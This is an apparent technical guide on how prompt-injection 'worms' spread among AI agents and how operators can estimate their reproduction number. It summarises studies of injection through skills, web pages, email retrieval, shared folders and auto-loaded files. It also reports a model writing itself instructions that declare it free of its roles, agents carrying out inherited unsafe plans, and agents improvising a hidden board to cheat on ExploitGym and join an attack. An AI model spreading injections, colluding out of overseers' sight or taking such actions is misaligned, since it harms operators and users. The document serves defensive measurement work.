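infected agents = agents flagged × share of flagged agents that are infected / share of infected agents that were flagged

At a threshold of 0.80, this gives 7 × (5/7) / (5/6) = 6. Estimating the second share requires also testing some agents below the threshold. It is wise to fix the threshold before an investigation and to report R at a stricter and a looser threshold too.

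**Records of where content came from** don't depend on wording. Each time an agent writes a message, the surrounding software logs which items were in its context. The model can't be relied on to supply this record because, as *AgentWorm* points out, it does not distinguish text in its context by origin. The records typically link too much. If an agent had 30 items in its context, its next message is linked to all 30, including those it ignored. The trail also breaks when a person copies text from one system into another. In the 20-hop experiment, some copies acquired a growing list of the agents that had carried them, but such lists can't reliably show who infected whom because any agent could drop a name or invent one.

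**Tests of behavior** check whether the agent does what the injection instructed. An auditor can load a copy of the agent's memory in an isolated environment, give it an ordinary invoice task and see where the invoices go. To test for beliefs rather than actions, Papadopoulos and colleagues asked questions designed to bring out the belief and had a model score the answers from 0 to 2. Such tests work whatever the injection's wording or language, but they don't identify the source, and an agent may have arrived at the behavior on its own. They also miss behavior that appears only in circumstances the test doesn't cover.

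Scoring can be unreliable too. In another experiment, with a team of six coding agents, the researchers tried judging whole transcripts and questioning agents afterward, but found both methods noisy. They instead scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3 and counted only a 3 as infected. This excluded agents that scored 1 or 2, which may have taken up part of the idea.

In an audit, text and embedding matches are best for finding agents worth checking. A behavior test can then settle whether each agent is infected, and the content records can narrow down which agents could have infected it. If several sources remain possible, splitting the infection equally among them at least keeps the total correct.

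### How injections change as they spread

The injected behavior can change as well as the wording. Papadopoulos and colleagues sent ideological injections, which promoted a belief rather than an action, through chains of up to ten hops. They counted an agent as infected if its files held content likely to be passed forward, whatever that content was about. Separately, they used their questions to score how much of the original belief remained.

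For some injections, the original belief faded while the infection rate held steady. One began as a call for AI rights, but by the later hops the agents had dropped that position and were passing on a custom of acknowledging and recording each agent they met. Another began by promoting American dominance and ended by expressing concern for the Linux system the agents ran on.

The researchers identify two reasons the wording changed. Agents merged the injection with the helpful persona in their default instructions, and each agent retold the message in its own words, often in a form that other agents would be more likely to accept. Injections that asked for word-for-word copying changed less.

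A chain like this gives two values of R. Suppose each infected agent meets four new agents and infects half of them with some version of the injection, but only half of those newly infected agents keep the original belief. R is 2 for all versions together and 1 for the version that still carries the belief. An operator needs the first value to know whether anything is spreading and the second to know whether the original harm is spreading with it. Under a case definition based only on the original behavior, this outbreak would appear to level off while the number of infected agents doubled each generation.

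Retelling can also stop an injection from spreading. The same team built a small imitation of Moltbook, where some posts infected a first agent but that agent's own posts were too diluted to infect a second. In *AgentWorm*, chains of up to five hops weakened mainly because models lost parts of the meaning when they passed the text on. But when Papadopoulos and colleagues retested the versions that survived the 20-hop runs, some spread better than the originals. An estimate of R from the first few hops may therefore be wrong for later ones.

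### A preference that no message mentions

In all these cases, the messages refer to the behavior, however loosely. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a bias could spread through messages that don't refer to it. They relied on the fact that a language model told to love a particular number may also become more likely to name a particular animal as its favorite, although the two have no obvious connection.

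The researchers told the first of six agents to favor such a number and to spread its enthusiasm. Each agent then talked to the next in line. The researchers then gave each agent its own messages as context and asked it 200 times for its favorite animal. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the target animal, which were under 1% of the total. The agents therefore passed on the number openly, and the preference for the animal also spread.

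The effect weakened with distance from the first agent. In the main experiment, on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, numbers linked to lions made the first agent name lions about 20 times as often as random numbers did, on average. For the next five agents the ratios were 6.3, 5.0, 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1. The comparison with random numbers is essential because a conversation about any number could change the answers. The sixth agent's rate rose as much as 437-fold for one animal when compared with a model that had had no conversation, but no more than 7.2-fold for any animal when compared with random numbers. By that point, only three of the ten animals differed significantly from the random-number baseline in statistical tests.

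A second experiment used a chain of three agents and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The team compared numbers chosen because they raised the first agent's accuracy with numbers chosen because they lowered it. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. These gaps are statistically detectable but small. Promptfoo's *Thought Virus Network Infection*, an entry on the paper in a catalog of AI vulnerabilities, lists no independent reproduction.

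There is no natural threshold here for calling an agent infected. If an agent counts as infected when it names lions at least three times as often as the random-number group, the infection reached the fourth agent. If the threshold is one and a half times, it reached all six. An auditor would need to set the threshold based on how much results vary within the random-number group, before looking at the agents being tested.

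Tracing is also difficult. An auditor could find the messages that carried the number only by already knowing which number to search for. Searching for messages about lions would find nothing, and a behavior test would reveal the preference only if it included questions about animals. The researchers also expect the link between number and animal to be specific to a model, so an agent running on a different model could pass on the number without acquiring the preference. This asymptomatic carrier would not meet the definition of infected, but leaving it out of the records would break the chain between the agents on either side of it.

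### When an agent passes an injection to its own next session

An agent can also write an injection for itself, as OpenAI's models did in their compaction summaries during training. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one case. While adding a feature to web software, a model summarized its work, then added instructions in which it declared itself free of the roles that bind other chatbots and not obliged to obey companies or governments.

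The model then returned to the software task and did not mention the instructions. They did not appear in a later summary, and OpenAI saw no difference in the model's behavior. The company says it saw such additions extremely rarely, in a training run separate from the one that produced the final Astra model.

By the definitions above, this agent was exposed to its own text but never infected. If its behavior had changed and it had been able to pass the instructions on, it would have been a first case with no source. An operator should count such cases as new introductions, along with injections from outside, and exclude them from R because no infected agent caused them.

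The continuation after each summary should not count as a new case either. If it did, an agent whose infection survived ten summaries would appear to have caused ten cases, and R would be 1 even if no second agent was ever infected. The summaries keep one agent infectious for longer, and the formula for R already accounts for the time infectious. But a summary that goes to a different agent, such as one taking over an unfinished job, is an ordinary contact, and the second agent becomes a new case if it meets the definition.

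## Measuring how often exposure leads to infection

A case definition lets an operator count infected agents, but the formula for R also requires the transmission probability. Most published attack success rates cover only part of the route from one agent to the next, so they can't be used directly as that probability.

### Four steps in one cycle

To complete a cycle, an injection has to get through four steps:

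1. **Reading.** An agent takes the content into its context.
2. **Acting.** The agent does what the injection instructs.
3. **Passing on.** The agent puts the instruction where another agent can read it.
4. **Usable copy.** The copy is still complete and clear enough to work on the next agent.

A tester can measure each step separately by counting only the agents that completed the previous step. Suppose infected agents deliver 1,000 messages that carry an injection, each to a different clean agent.

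| Step | Agents remaining | Rate for this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 1,000 | – |
| Reading | 800 | 80% |
| Acting | 720 | 90% |
| Passing on | 216 | 30% |
| Usable copy | 108 | 50% |

A study that measured only the acting step would report 90% success, but the rate per full cycle is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.108, or about 11%. An infected agent that delivers 20 such messages would therefore cause about two new cases, not the 18 implied by the 90% figure.

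If the contact log counts only messages that agents read, the transmission probability must leave out the chance that a message is read, or that chance is counted twice. In this example, 16 reads at a transmission probability of 13.5% give about two cases, the same as 20 deliveries at 10.8%.

Agents also don't always take the steps in order. Some pass an instruction on without acting on it, and multiplying the rates for each step leaves them out. They need a separate count because they can infect others without showing symptoms.

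### Simulated populations in 2024

Two studies from 2024 set a pattern for later work, although the models they tested are now long out of date. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images. In each round, the researchers randomly paired each asker with an answerer, assigning the roles at random too. The asker chose an image from its album, a memory of recent images, and sent it with a question. The answerer replied and saved the image in its own album. The researchers started an outbreak by giving one agent an image altered to make the model misbehave.

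Their model of the outbreak uses three probabilities:

- β is the chance that an asker carrying the image infects a clean answerer.
- α is the chance that a carrier misbehaves in a given round.
- γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. This happens when newer images push the altered one out of its album.

A carrier is the asker in about half the rounds and remains a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average. While almost every other agent is clean, that gives

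R = β / (2γ)

Gu and colleagues give an equivalent threshold, in which the outbreak dies out if β is no more than twice γ. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, R is 4, and the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%. R does not depend on the symptom probability α, so an operator who counted only misbehaving agents could underestimate the number of carriers without seeing any change in the threshold.

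In the largest simulation, the infection reached almost all of the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. That seems too fast for a single starting agent. Even if every exposure caused infection and no agent recovered, the number of carriers would grow by half each round on average and take about 34 rounds to go from one to a million. The round count is best treated as approximate.

Some outbreaks failed when the researchers tightly limited how much they could alter the image. On the project page, Gu and colleagues attribute most of these failures to a low α, meaning that agents carried the image but did not misbehave. Two of the four steps were easy by design, because every answerer received the asker's image and an image file stays the same however many times agents pass it on.

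Text is harder to pass on intact, because an agent usually has to reproduce it. Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested this in *Prompt Infection* with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents working in sequence. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page that contained an injection, and the others refined its output. One version of the injection told each agent to pass on a copy, and a control version lacked this instruction.

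When all the agents shared the full message history, the self-copying version had a 13.92% higher success rate than the control with GPT-4o and did about three times as well with GPT-3.5. When each agent saw only part of the history, the self-copying version's success fell by about 20%, because a single resistant agent could stop the spread. The control version rarely got past two agents. However, the control did better on average at data theft, which needs several agents to cooperate, once there were more than three agents, probably because the self-copying version gave each agent one more task to get right.

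GPT-4o was easier to infect overall than GPT-3.5, even though it was better at recognizing attacks. When self-copying attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injection in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 more often did nothing, made an error or copied the injection incompletely. Much of GPT-3.5's apparent resistance therefore came from its inability to follow the injected instructions and pass them on, so upgrading to a more capable model could remove it.

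Lee and Tiwari also built a simulated town in which GPT-4o agents met in random pairs. The infection took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. The agents recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model rated them. Unless the injection also influenced its own importance rating, agents stopped recalling it and the outbreak ended after three turns.

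The same study introduced a defense called LLM tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver can tell it from a user's request. On its own, tagging reduced attack success by only 5%. It did much better in combination:

| Defense used with tagging | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Special symbols that mark text from other agents | 0% |
| An instruction never to modify the user's instructions | 3% |
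| The user's instructions placed around each agent's message | 16% |

These figures may not hold against a determined attacker. Marking text with symbols, used alone, had also stopped every attack at first, but 76% of attempts succeeded after the researchers adapted the attack. They wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get past tagging.

Later work found that outbreaks can still spread among agents running newer models. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated three populations of 30 agents for each model. The injected goal spread to 90–100% of agents running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77–97% of those running Kimi-K2.6, and 60–80% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. The longest chains reached seven or eight hops. But the number of infected agents rose by roughly one every two time steps, without the rapid multiplication seen in *Agent Smith*, probably because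 agents could infect each other only as often as they exchanged files. In *Agent Smith*, every agent met a new random partner in every round, which few real networks would allow.

### The full cycle in AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that covers the most steps. The earlier version of their paper, *ClawWorm*, reported 1,800 trials on four models and a success rate of 64.5%. The current version, *AgentWorm*, adds a fifth model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super, which brings the total to 2,250 trials and the success rate to 63%. The results below come from *AgentWorm*.

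Each trial put a clean OpenClaw agent in contact with one that the researchers had already infected. An infection counted as successful only if it met all three conditions described earlier. The researchers checked persistence by reading the agent's configuration file, and execution by restarting the agent and looking for files that the injected instruction would create. They checked propagation by giving the agent a routine request in a new channel and seeing whether its reply carried the injection.

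The experiment tested three routes of infection. The infected agent could point the other agent to a web page, recommend a skill (an add-on package from a public marketplace), or send the instruction directly in a message.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
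| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| **All models** | **51%** | **82%** | **55%** | **63%** |

The route an injection takes can affect its success as much as the model does. Most injections failed against GLM-5 when they arrived through web pages or messages, but nine in ten succeeded when they arrived through skills, so the model's 56% average does not describe any single route well. In Zhang and colleagues' results, success with direct messages to GLM-5 ranged from 16% to 62% depending on the task, although they conclude that success does not depend on what the injection tells the agent to do.

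The 63% is also not a rate per contact, because each trial gave the infected agent up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each. The average success rate on the first attempt was about 46%.

| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
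| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

The last column is not from the study. It shows the infection rate expected after three attempts if the second and third were as likely to succeed as the first. The actual rate after up to three attempts was lower for every model, so an agent that resisted once was more likely than average to resist again. This is probably partly because some routes were difficult on every attempt. Repeat contacts therefore add infections, but fewer than an operator would predict from the first-contact rate.

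Kimi-K2.5 saved the injection in 65% of trials, executed it in 48% and passed it on in 55%. Its success rate, the share of trials that met all three conditions, was 40%. Of the trials in which it saved the injection, it executed it in 74% (48/65), and of those, it met all three conditions in 83% (40/48). Multiplying 65% by these conditional rates gives the success rate (0.65 × 0.74 × 0.83 = 0.40). Multiplying the three original rates gives only 17%, because each is a share of all trials, not just those that met the previous condition.

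Kimi-K2.5 also passed the injection on more often than it executed it, so some agents must have been carriers without symptoms. A test of OpenClaw's own security settings showed this more clearly. On four of the models, the researchers allowed agents to run either no shell commands or only a few harmless ones. This prevented the harm the injections were meant to cause, since execution fell to zero and so did overall success, which required execution. But it reduced the spread only slightly. Agents still saved the injection in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, which discards any changes to its files when the session ends, reduced the rates of saving, executing and passing on the injection to zero.

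Zhang and colleagues started 90 chains and followed each for up to five hops. A skill passed each hop 96% of the time, a web page 86% and a direct message 74%. At those rates, 82% of skill chains and 22% of message chains would survive five hops. Skill files and web pages stay the same at every hop, but each agent has to rewrite the message. During rewriting, an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a peer, and the steps became vaguer. A test with a single pair of agents would miss this failure to produce a usable copy.

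The 86% hop rate for web pages is higher than any model achieved with web pages in the main trials, which suggests that the chain tests counted success differently. The hop rates therefore can't simply replace the trial rates.

Infection rates in real use are probably lower than those in the study, whose channels were quiet. Real channels carry other messages that compete for an agent's attention, and people in them might notice a strange request. The rate also depends on the agent software. When the researchers adapted the skill attack to Hermes Agent, another agent system, it succeeded 57% of the time with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. A measured transmission probability therefore applies to a particular combination of model, software and route.

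### Agents that inherit an unsafe plan

An agent may also pick up an unsafe plan by taking over another agent's unfinished work. Wu and colleagues built the RogueHandoff-20 benchmark to measure how often agents carry out such a plan. Its 20 scenarios cover areas such as software releases, medical privacy and refunds. In each one, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third for taking a prohibited action and a fourth for resolving the problem safely.

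The researchers ran three versions of every scenario. The agent being tested got a legitimate task in the normal version and a harmful request in the direct version. In the inherited version, it got a history in which an agent had received the same harmful request, inspected the situation and called the prohibited tool, but the call had not yet returned a result. The agent being tested was then told only to continue. A version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals wrote these histories. A protected log recorded whether the agent being tested took the prohibited action.

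| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Inherited plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Every model took the prohibited action more often after inheriting the plan than after a direct request, by 5 to 45 percentage points. So how often a model refuses harmful requests is a poor predictor of how it treats work that another agent appears to have started. A model that a third-party provider labeled GPT-5.5 showed a similar gap (21% after a direct request and 53% after inheriting the plan), although the researchers had to give it the unfinished action as text.

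With 20 scenarios and one run of each, some of the differences could be due to chance. That is unlikely for deepseek-v4-flash, where nine scenarios changed from safe to harmful and none changed the other way. For Qwen3.8-27B, two changed in one direction and one in the other.

A fully specified action seems to be far more infectious than a long but unfinished argument for it. When the researchers cut the inherited histories short at about a quarter, half and three quarters of their length, DeepSeek took the prohibited action in none of 60 runs, compared with 85% of runs with complete histories. The smaller GLM model took it in six of 60, and in all six the shortened history still contained a complete tool call. DeepSeek's result isn't evidence of resistance, because none of its 60 runs with shortened histories ended safely. The agent ran out of time in 22 and left the problem unresolved in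 38.

Wu and colleagues warn against reading the 40–95% range as a natural infection rate. The researchers created the exposure, using invented histories from a model with weakened safeguards, and placed each history where the agent would treat it as its own recent work. Messages between agents in practice may carry less authority. The 0–5% rate on normal tasks also does not establish how often agents go wrong unprompted. The scenarios were not a random sample, and even if they had been, a result of zero in 20 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%.

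RogueHandoff-20 provides no evidence of onward spread either, because each run ended with one agent. Of the four steps, the benchmark guarantees that the agent reads the plan and measures whether it acts on it. It does not test whether the agent would pass the plan to another agent or whether the copy would be usable.

### How resistance has changed

Developers report that their models have become much harder to inject. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training an attacking model against a group of defending models, then using its attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of direct attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities did not decline and it did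 not refuse more legitimate requests.

The attackers have improved as well. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of indirect injection scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. A network that passes a test with handwritten injections may therefore still be vulnerable. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including canceling another customer's order.

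These are a developer's own figures, and GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so its 0.05% failure rate on GPT-Red's direct injections may not apply to other attackers. The related model Luna failed on only 2.94% of the indirect attacks in the OpenAI tests that TechRepublic reported, but the injected goal in *Share-Borne AI Virus* reached 60–80% of Luna agents.

Differences between the attacks may explain most of that gap, and repeated exposure could explain some of it. If an agent has a 3% chance of infection at each independent exposure, its chance of infection after 30 exposures is 1 − 0.97^30, or 60%. The retries in *AgentWorm* suggest that real exposures are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a low infection rate in a single test gives little reassurance about an agent that reads the same infected folder all day.

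### Testing a network

The rate depends on the model, the software, the route and the attack, so an operator can't safely take it from a published study. The following protocol measures it with a harmless instruction.

1. **Build an isolated copy.** Use the same models, default instructions, tools and saved memory as the real network. Replace email, web access and payments with stand-ins. Use the marker test from the audit of communication channels to confirm that nothing in the copy can reach the real network.
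2. **Choose a harmless marker instruction.** It might ask the agent to add a random code to the end of a summary and to mention the request in its output. A new code for each trial shows which exposure caused which result and makes an accidental match very unlikely.
3. **Deliver it through the usual channels.** Mix it with ordinary messages and files, and give the agent a normal task. Count each contact as one trial, and record repeat contacts separately from first ones.
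4. **Record the four steps separately.** Check whether the agent read the instruction, added the code and passed the request on. Record errors and timeouts as their own category, because an agent that crashed did not resist anything.
5. **Carry the copies by hand.** Give what the first agent wrote to a fresh agent, and see whether that agent adds the code. This measures whether the copy is usable, and the instruction cannot spread any further than the tester takes it.
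6. **Run a control.** Repeat the tasks without the marker, and with the same request coming directly from the user. If agents often fail to add the code even when the user asks, a low infection rate may only mean that the task is too hard.

In longer chains, the number of infected agents can quickly grow too large to track. Papadopoulos and colleagues solved this by simulating a fixed number of paired conversations at each hop. They cleared each agent's context between sessions, and a language model then checked the files the receiving agent had changed. An operator could run 100 conversations per hop, drawing the senders from the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of receivers infected at each hop estimates the transmission probability there, and a fall from hop to hop would show that the instruction spreads less effectively as agents pass it on.

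#### How many trials

Even a very low transmission probability can sustain an outbreak. If an infected agent makes 200 contacts before someone cleans it, a probability of 1% per contact gives an R of 2. A test with no infections in 20 trials can't rule out a probability as high as 13.9%, which would give an R of about 28.

If no infections appear in n independent trials, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

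highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of exposures lead to infection, an operator needs 299 trials without a single infection. This test doesn't estimate the rate precisely. If the rate is near 1%, 300 trials will produce about three infections, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.9%. Estimating a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 trials.

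Measuring the steps separately can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose half of the agents that read an instruction act on it, a tenth of those pass it on, and a fifth of the copies are usable, for an overall rate of 1%. With 400 trials of each step, or 1,200 in all, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 0.37 percentage points, compared with about 0.56 for 1,200 trials of the full cycle. This works only if the trials of each step start from actual outputs of the previous step. Testing the last step with a clean copy of the original instruction would miss the damage done by retelling.

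Repeating one scenario many times also adds less information than the total suggests. If each scenario has m trials, and the results within a scenario have a correlation of ρ, the total is worth

effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If trials of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,500 trials split evenly across 30 scenarios give only about as much information as 254 independent trials. Using many tasks and wordings, with a few trials of each, is better.

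#### Which models to test, and when to test again

The infection rate depends on both the sending model, which affects whether a copy is usable, and the receiving model, which affects whether an agent acts on it. A network with three models therefore has nine rates, counting pairs in which both agents run the same model. The average of all nine could be low even if one pair's rate is high enough to sustain an outbreak. Testing every pair at 1,500 trials each takes 13,500 trials, so it makes sense to begin with the pairs that exchange the most content. The tester can also save several hundred real outputs from each sending model and show the same outputs to every receiving model.

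A marker test can overestimate how often dangerous injections succeed, because a model may follow a harmless request more readily than a harmful one. It can also underestimate that rate, because a plain request lacks the persuasion that a skilled or automated attacker would add. Running the test at several levels of persuasion gives a range of rates, and the upper end is safer for setting a limit on contacts.

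Any rate applies only to the versions tested. A new model can lower it sharply, as GPT-5.6 did for some attacks, or raise it by copying instructions more accurately, as GPT-4o did compared with GPT-3.5. Changes to default instructions, tools or agent software can also raise or lower it. After each change, an operator can run the 299-trial check on the main pairs and repeat the full measurement for any pair that shows an infection. Keeping one set of tests the same makes the results comparable over time, while a second set, updated with newly discovered attacks, shows whether agents that resist the first set also resist newer attacks.

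## Counting spread through shared documents, memories and message boards

R depends on the number of contacts an infected agent causes as well as on the transmission probability. These contacts are easy to undercount when the agent writes to a shared content store. A shared content store is anything that many agents read and some can write to, such as a document folder, retrieval database, wiki or message board.

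### Why the count of new recipients stays flat

A scanning worm has to be running and open a connection to every machine it tries to infect. An agent that saves an injection in a shared document doesn't have to contact the agents that read it, or be running when they do. Suppose an agent writes to a folder every day, and 30 other agents also use that folder every day. The agent adds one page of meeting notes containing an injection, and the other 30 open it over the next ten days. A throttle on new recipients wouldn't delay any of this, because the count of new recipients is zero for all 31 agents.

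The agent that wrote the page may have finished its task, and stopped being infectious, within an hour, while the page stayed infectious for ten days. In that case, an operator who starts looking for the source on the tenth day will not find it among the running agents.

A store also preserves the wording, as the skill files and web pages did in the *AgentWorm* chains. All 30 readers of the meeting notes get the original text, no matter when they open them.

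### The arithmetic of a shared store

Call a document that contains the injection a carrying document. For spread through documents,

R = carrying documents per infected agent × readers per document × transmission probability

Suppose half of infected agents write one carrying document and the rest write none, for an average of 0.5. Each document has 30 readers, and 4% of readers take up the behavior. Then

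R = 0.5 × 30 × 0.04 = 0.6

An outbreak with this R dies out after an average of 2.5 cases, including the first. The 30 readers come from 3 new readers a day over the 10 days before the company archives a document. Now suppose the company decides to keep documents up for 20 days, and they go on attracting 3 new readers a day. Each has 60 readers, and

R = 0.5 × 60 × 0.04 = 1.2

The outbreak now grows, although the agents write no more documents than before and resist injections just as well. Each day a document stays up adds 0.06 to R, so R reaches the threshold of 1 at just under 17 days. A records manager could set a longer retention period than that without anyone in security hearing about it.

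The number of readers has a ceiling. If only 40 agents can open the folder, a document can't have 60 different readers, and R levels off at 0.8 no matter how long the document stays up. Restricting who can read a folder therefore limits R even when nobody knows which documents are infected. (Repeat reads would make the true figure somewhat higher.)

Average readership can also be misleading. Suppose a folder holds ten documents, nine with 10 readers each and one popular template with 210. The average is 30 readers. But agents often write where they read, and if they add text to each document in proportion to its readership, 70% of injected text ends up in the template. A piece of injected text then has 150 potential readers on average, and R is 3, five times what the simple average gives. An operator should weight each document's readership by how often infected agents write to it.

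Estimating R too early is another source of error. After five days, a 20-day document has had 15 of its 60 readers and caused a quarter of its eventual cases. An operator who estimates R then gets 0.3 instead of 1.2, and would wrongly conclude that the outbreak is dying out.

When a network has several stores and several kinds of agent, the same products go into a next-generation matrix, a table of how many cases of each type a single case of any given type causes.

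### Stored email

In an email assistant, the store can be the user's mailbox. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a worm for such assistants in *Here Comes The AI Worm* and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. They tested it only in the laboratory, on an assistant they had written and a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The models they used are long out of date, but the worm's route is still a clear example of spread through a store.

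The assistants used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for text related to the current request and gives the model what it finds.

1. An email carrying the injection arrives, and the assistant adds it to the database automatically.
2. Later, the user asks for help with another email. The software looks for stored emails similar to the new one and may retrieve the carrying email.
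3. If it does, the model may copy the injection into the draft.
4. The recipient's assistant adds the new email to its own database.

The chance that one generated email carries the injection onward is therefore

retrieval probability × copying probability

Cohen and colleagues report that the worm compromised a new assistant about once for every five emails generated, so the probabilities of retrieval and copying multiply to about 0.2. Retrieval in 25% of cases and copying in 80% of those would give that result, as would retrieval in 80% and copying in 25% of those. The difference matters to an operator because giving the model fewer stored emails makes retrieval less likely, while using a more resistant model makes copying less likely.

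At 0.2 infections per email, R passes 1 once an infected assistant has written to more than five different uninfected assistants. A busy user's assistant might do that in a morning. If a user writes only to the same two colleagues all week, the assistant can infect at most those two colleagues' assistants. The original email might sit in the database for months before a request on a related subject retrieves it, and a log of incoming contacts would record its arrival but not its retrieval.

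Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that compares the model's input with its output and flags suspicious similarities. It caught every worm email in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean ones. When infections are rare, even that low rate would make most of its alarms false. If 10 of 10,000 emails carried a worm, the filter would flag all 10 and about 150 clean ones. The filter still worked on worms with unfamiliar wording, but because it looks for copying, it might miss an injection that each assistant rephrases.

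### Files that agents load automatically

Many agents keep notes, task lists and instructions in files that their software loads automatically. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) studied how worms spread through such files in three open-source agent systems, which they leave unnamed while the developers work on fixes. Their analysis tool traced which files could enter the model's context and found 31 that could persist between sessions and that the agent had permission to change.

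Zha and Wang argue that reading is the main threat to an agent's integrity, because reading an attacker's text may change what the agent does next. In conventional security, reading is usually a concern because it can leak secrets, while writing is the concern for integrity. In the dangerous sequence they describe, an agent writes text that an attacker has influenced, the software later loads that text into a model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action.

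The finding supports counting a contact when an agent reads a file, because an infected file that loads on a schedule can cause new cases without further action by the attacker. Writes still matter, because a file is dangerous to read only after the infection has been written to it.

Scheduled loading also escapes every rule that counts new contacts. An agent that checks its task list every half hour, for example, reads the same familiar file 48 times a day. If only that agent uses the file, an injection in it prolongs one case. If 30 agents load the file, it is a shared store, and each of them has dozens of chances a day to become infected. Operators should therefore find out which automatically loaded files more than one agent uses.

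Of the 31 files, 26 enter the model's context as part of the user's request and five as part of its standing instructions. Zha and Wang found that agents followed injections more often when the file was part of the user's request, but they describe compliance only as "high" and "lower", so their results can't be used to estimate a transmission probability. They also demonstrated a chain of three hops between different agent systems. This shows that a mixed network is not necessarily safe, but it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed.

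Their proposed defense breaks the sequence at several points. It stops the software from reloading outside text, locks configuration files, keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory, and limits what an agent can do after it reads outside content. In their tests, it blocked every attack they had demonstrated and did not disrupt ordinary work. They also prove that no worm can persist under these rules, provided the labels marking outside text stay attached. That may be the hard part in practice, since the text can pass through a summary or a person's clipboard.

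### Documents that people reuse

In Måløy's demonstration with Microsoft Copilot, people help spread the infection when they choose infected documents as sources for new ones. As Joos describes it, a tampered market analysis from the internet could alter a company's financial report, which could then infect later reports. An infected template can infect a new document each time somebody uses it.

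Users are unlikely to notice the instructions because the formatting hides them. Copilot discards formatting before it processes the text, so it still reads them. After 144 days without a fix, Måløy published his findings but withheld the text of the injection.

For shared documents, counting infected files makes more sense than counting infected agents, because a Copilot session may last a few minutes and leave nothing behind except the file. R is then the number of new documents that people build from one infected document, multiplied by the chance that Copilot copies the malicious instructions into each one. If people use an infected quarterly report template to create 12 files and Copilot copies the instructions into a quarter of them, R is 3. No one has published the real copying rate in Word.

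Counting documents instead of agents gives the same answer about whether an outbreak will grow. In the folder example, each carrying document has 30 readers, 4% of them become infected, and each infected agent writes 0.5 carrying documents on average. Each carrying document therefore leads to 0.6 new ones, and each infected agent likewise leads to 0.6 new infected agents.

### Rates of injected posts

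Operators may also come across figures for the share of injected items in a store. In the Moltbook search by Papadopoulos and colleagues, about 0.3% of posts seemed designed to spread themselves. At that rate, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen posts a day would encounter one every three or four days on average.

The 0.3% is a rate per post, but exposure depends on the rate per read. Feeds don't show posts at random, so a single injected post near the top could have more readers than all the others combined. To count exposures, an operator would need the number of distinct readers of each post. The 0.3% also doesn't show how many Moltbook agents were infected, because a few accounts wrote most of the posts in each cluster.

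### The Hugging Face message board

The best-documented case of agents using a shared store is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody planted an injection. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks them to break into a program through a specific weakness, and OpenAI meant them to work separately. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and the agents assigned to them began looking for ways to cheat.

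Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They work for the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research, and spent six days at OpenAI with the contents of the board and about 1,300 agent transcripts. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors, so their counts are approximate.

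OpenAI's agents improvised the board in Artifactory, the repository they installed software packages from. On July 8, an agent working on an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in the repository's cache and that other agents could see them. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours after this first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

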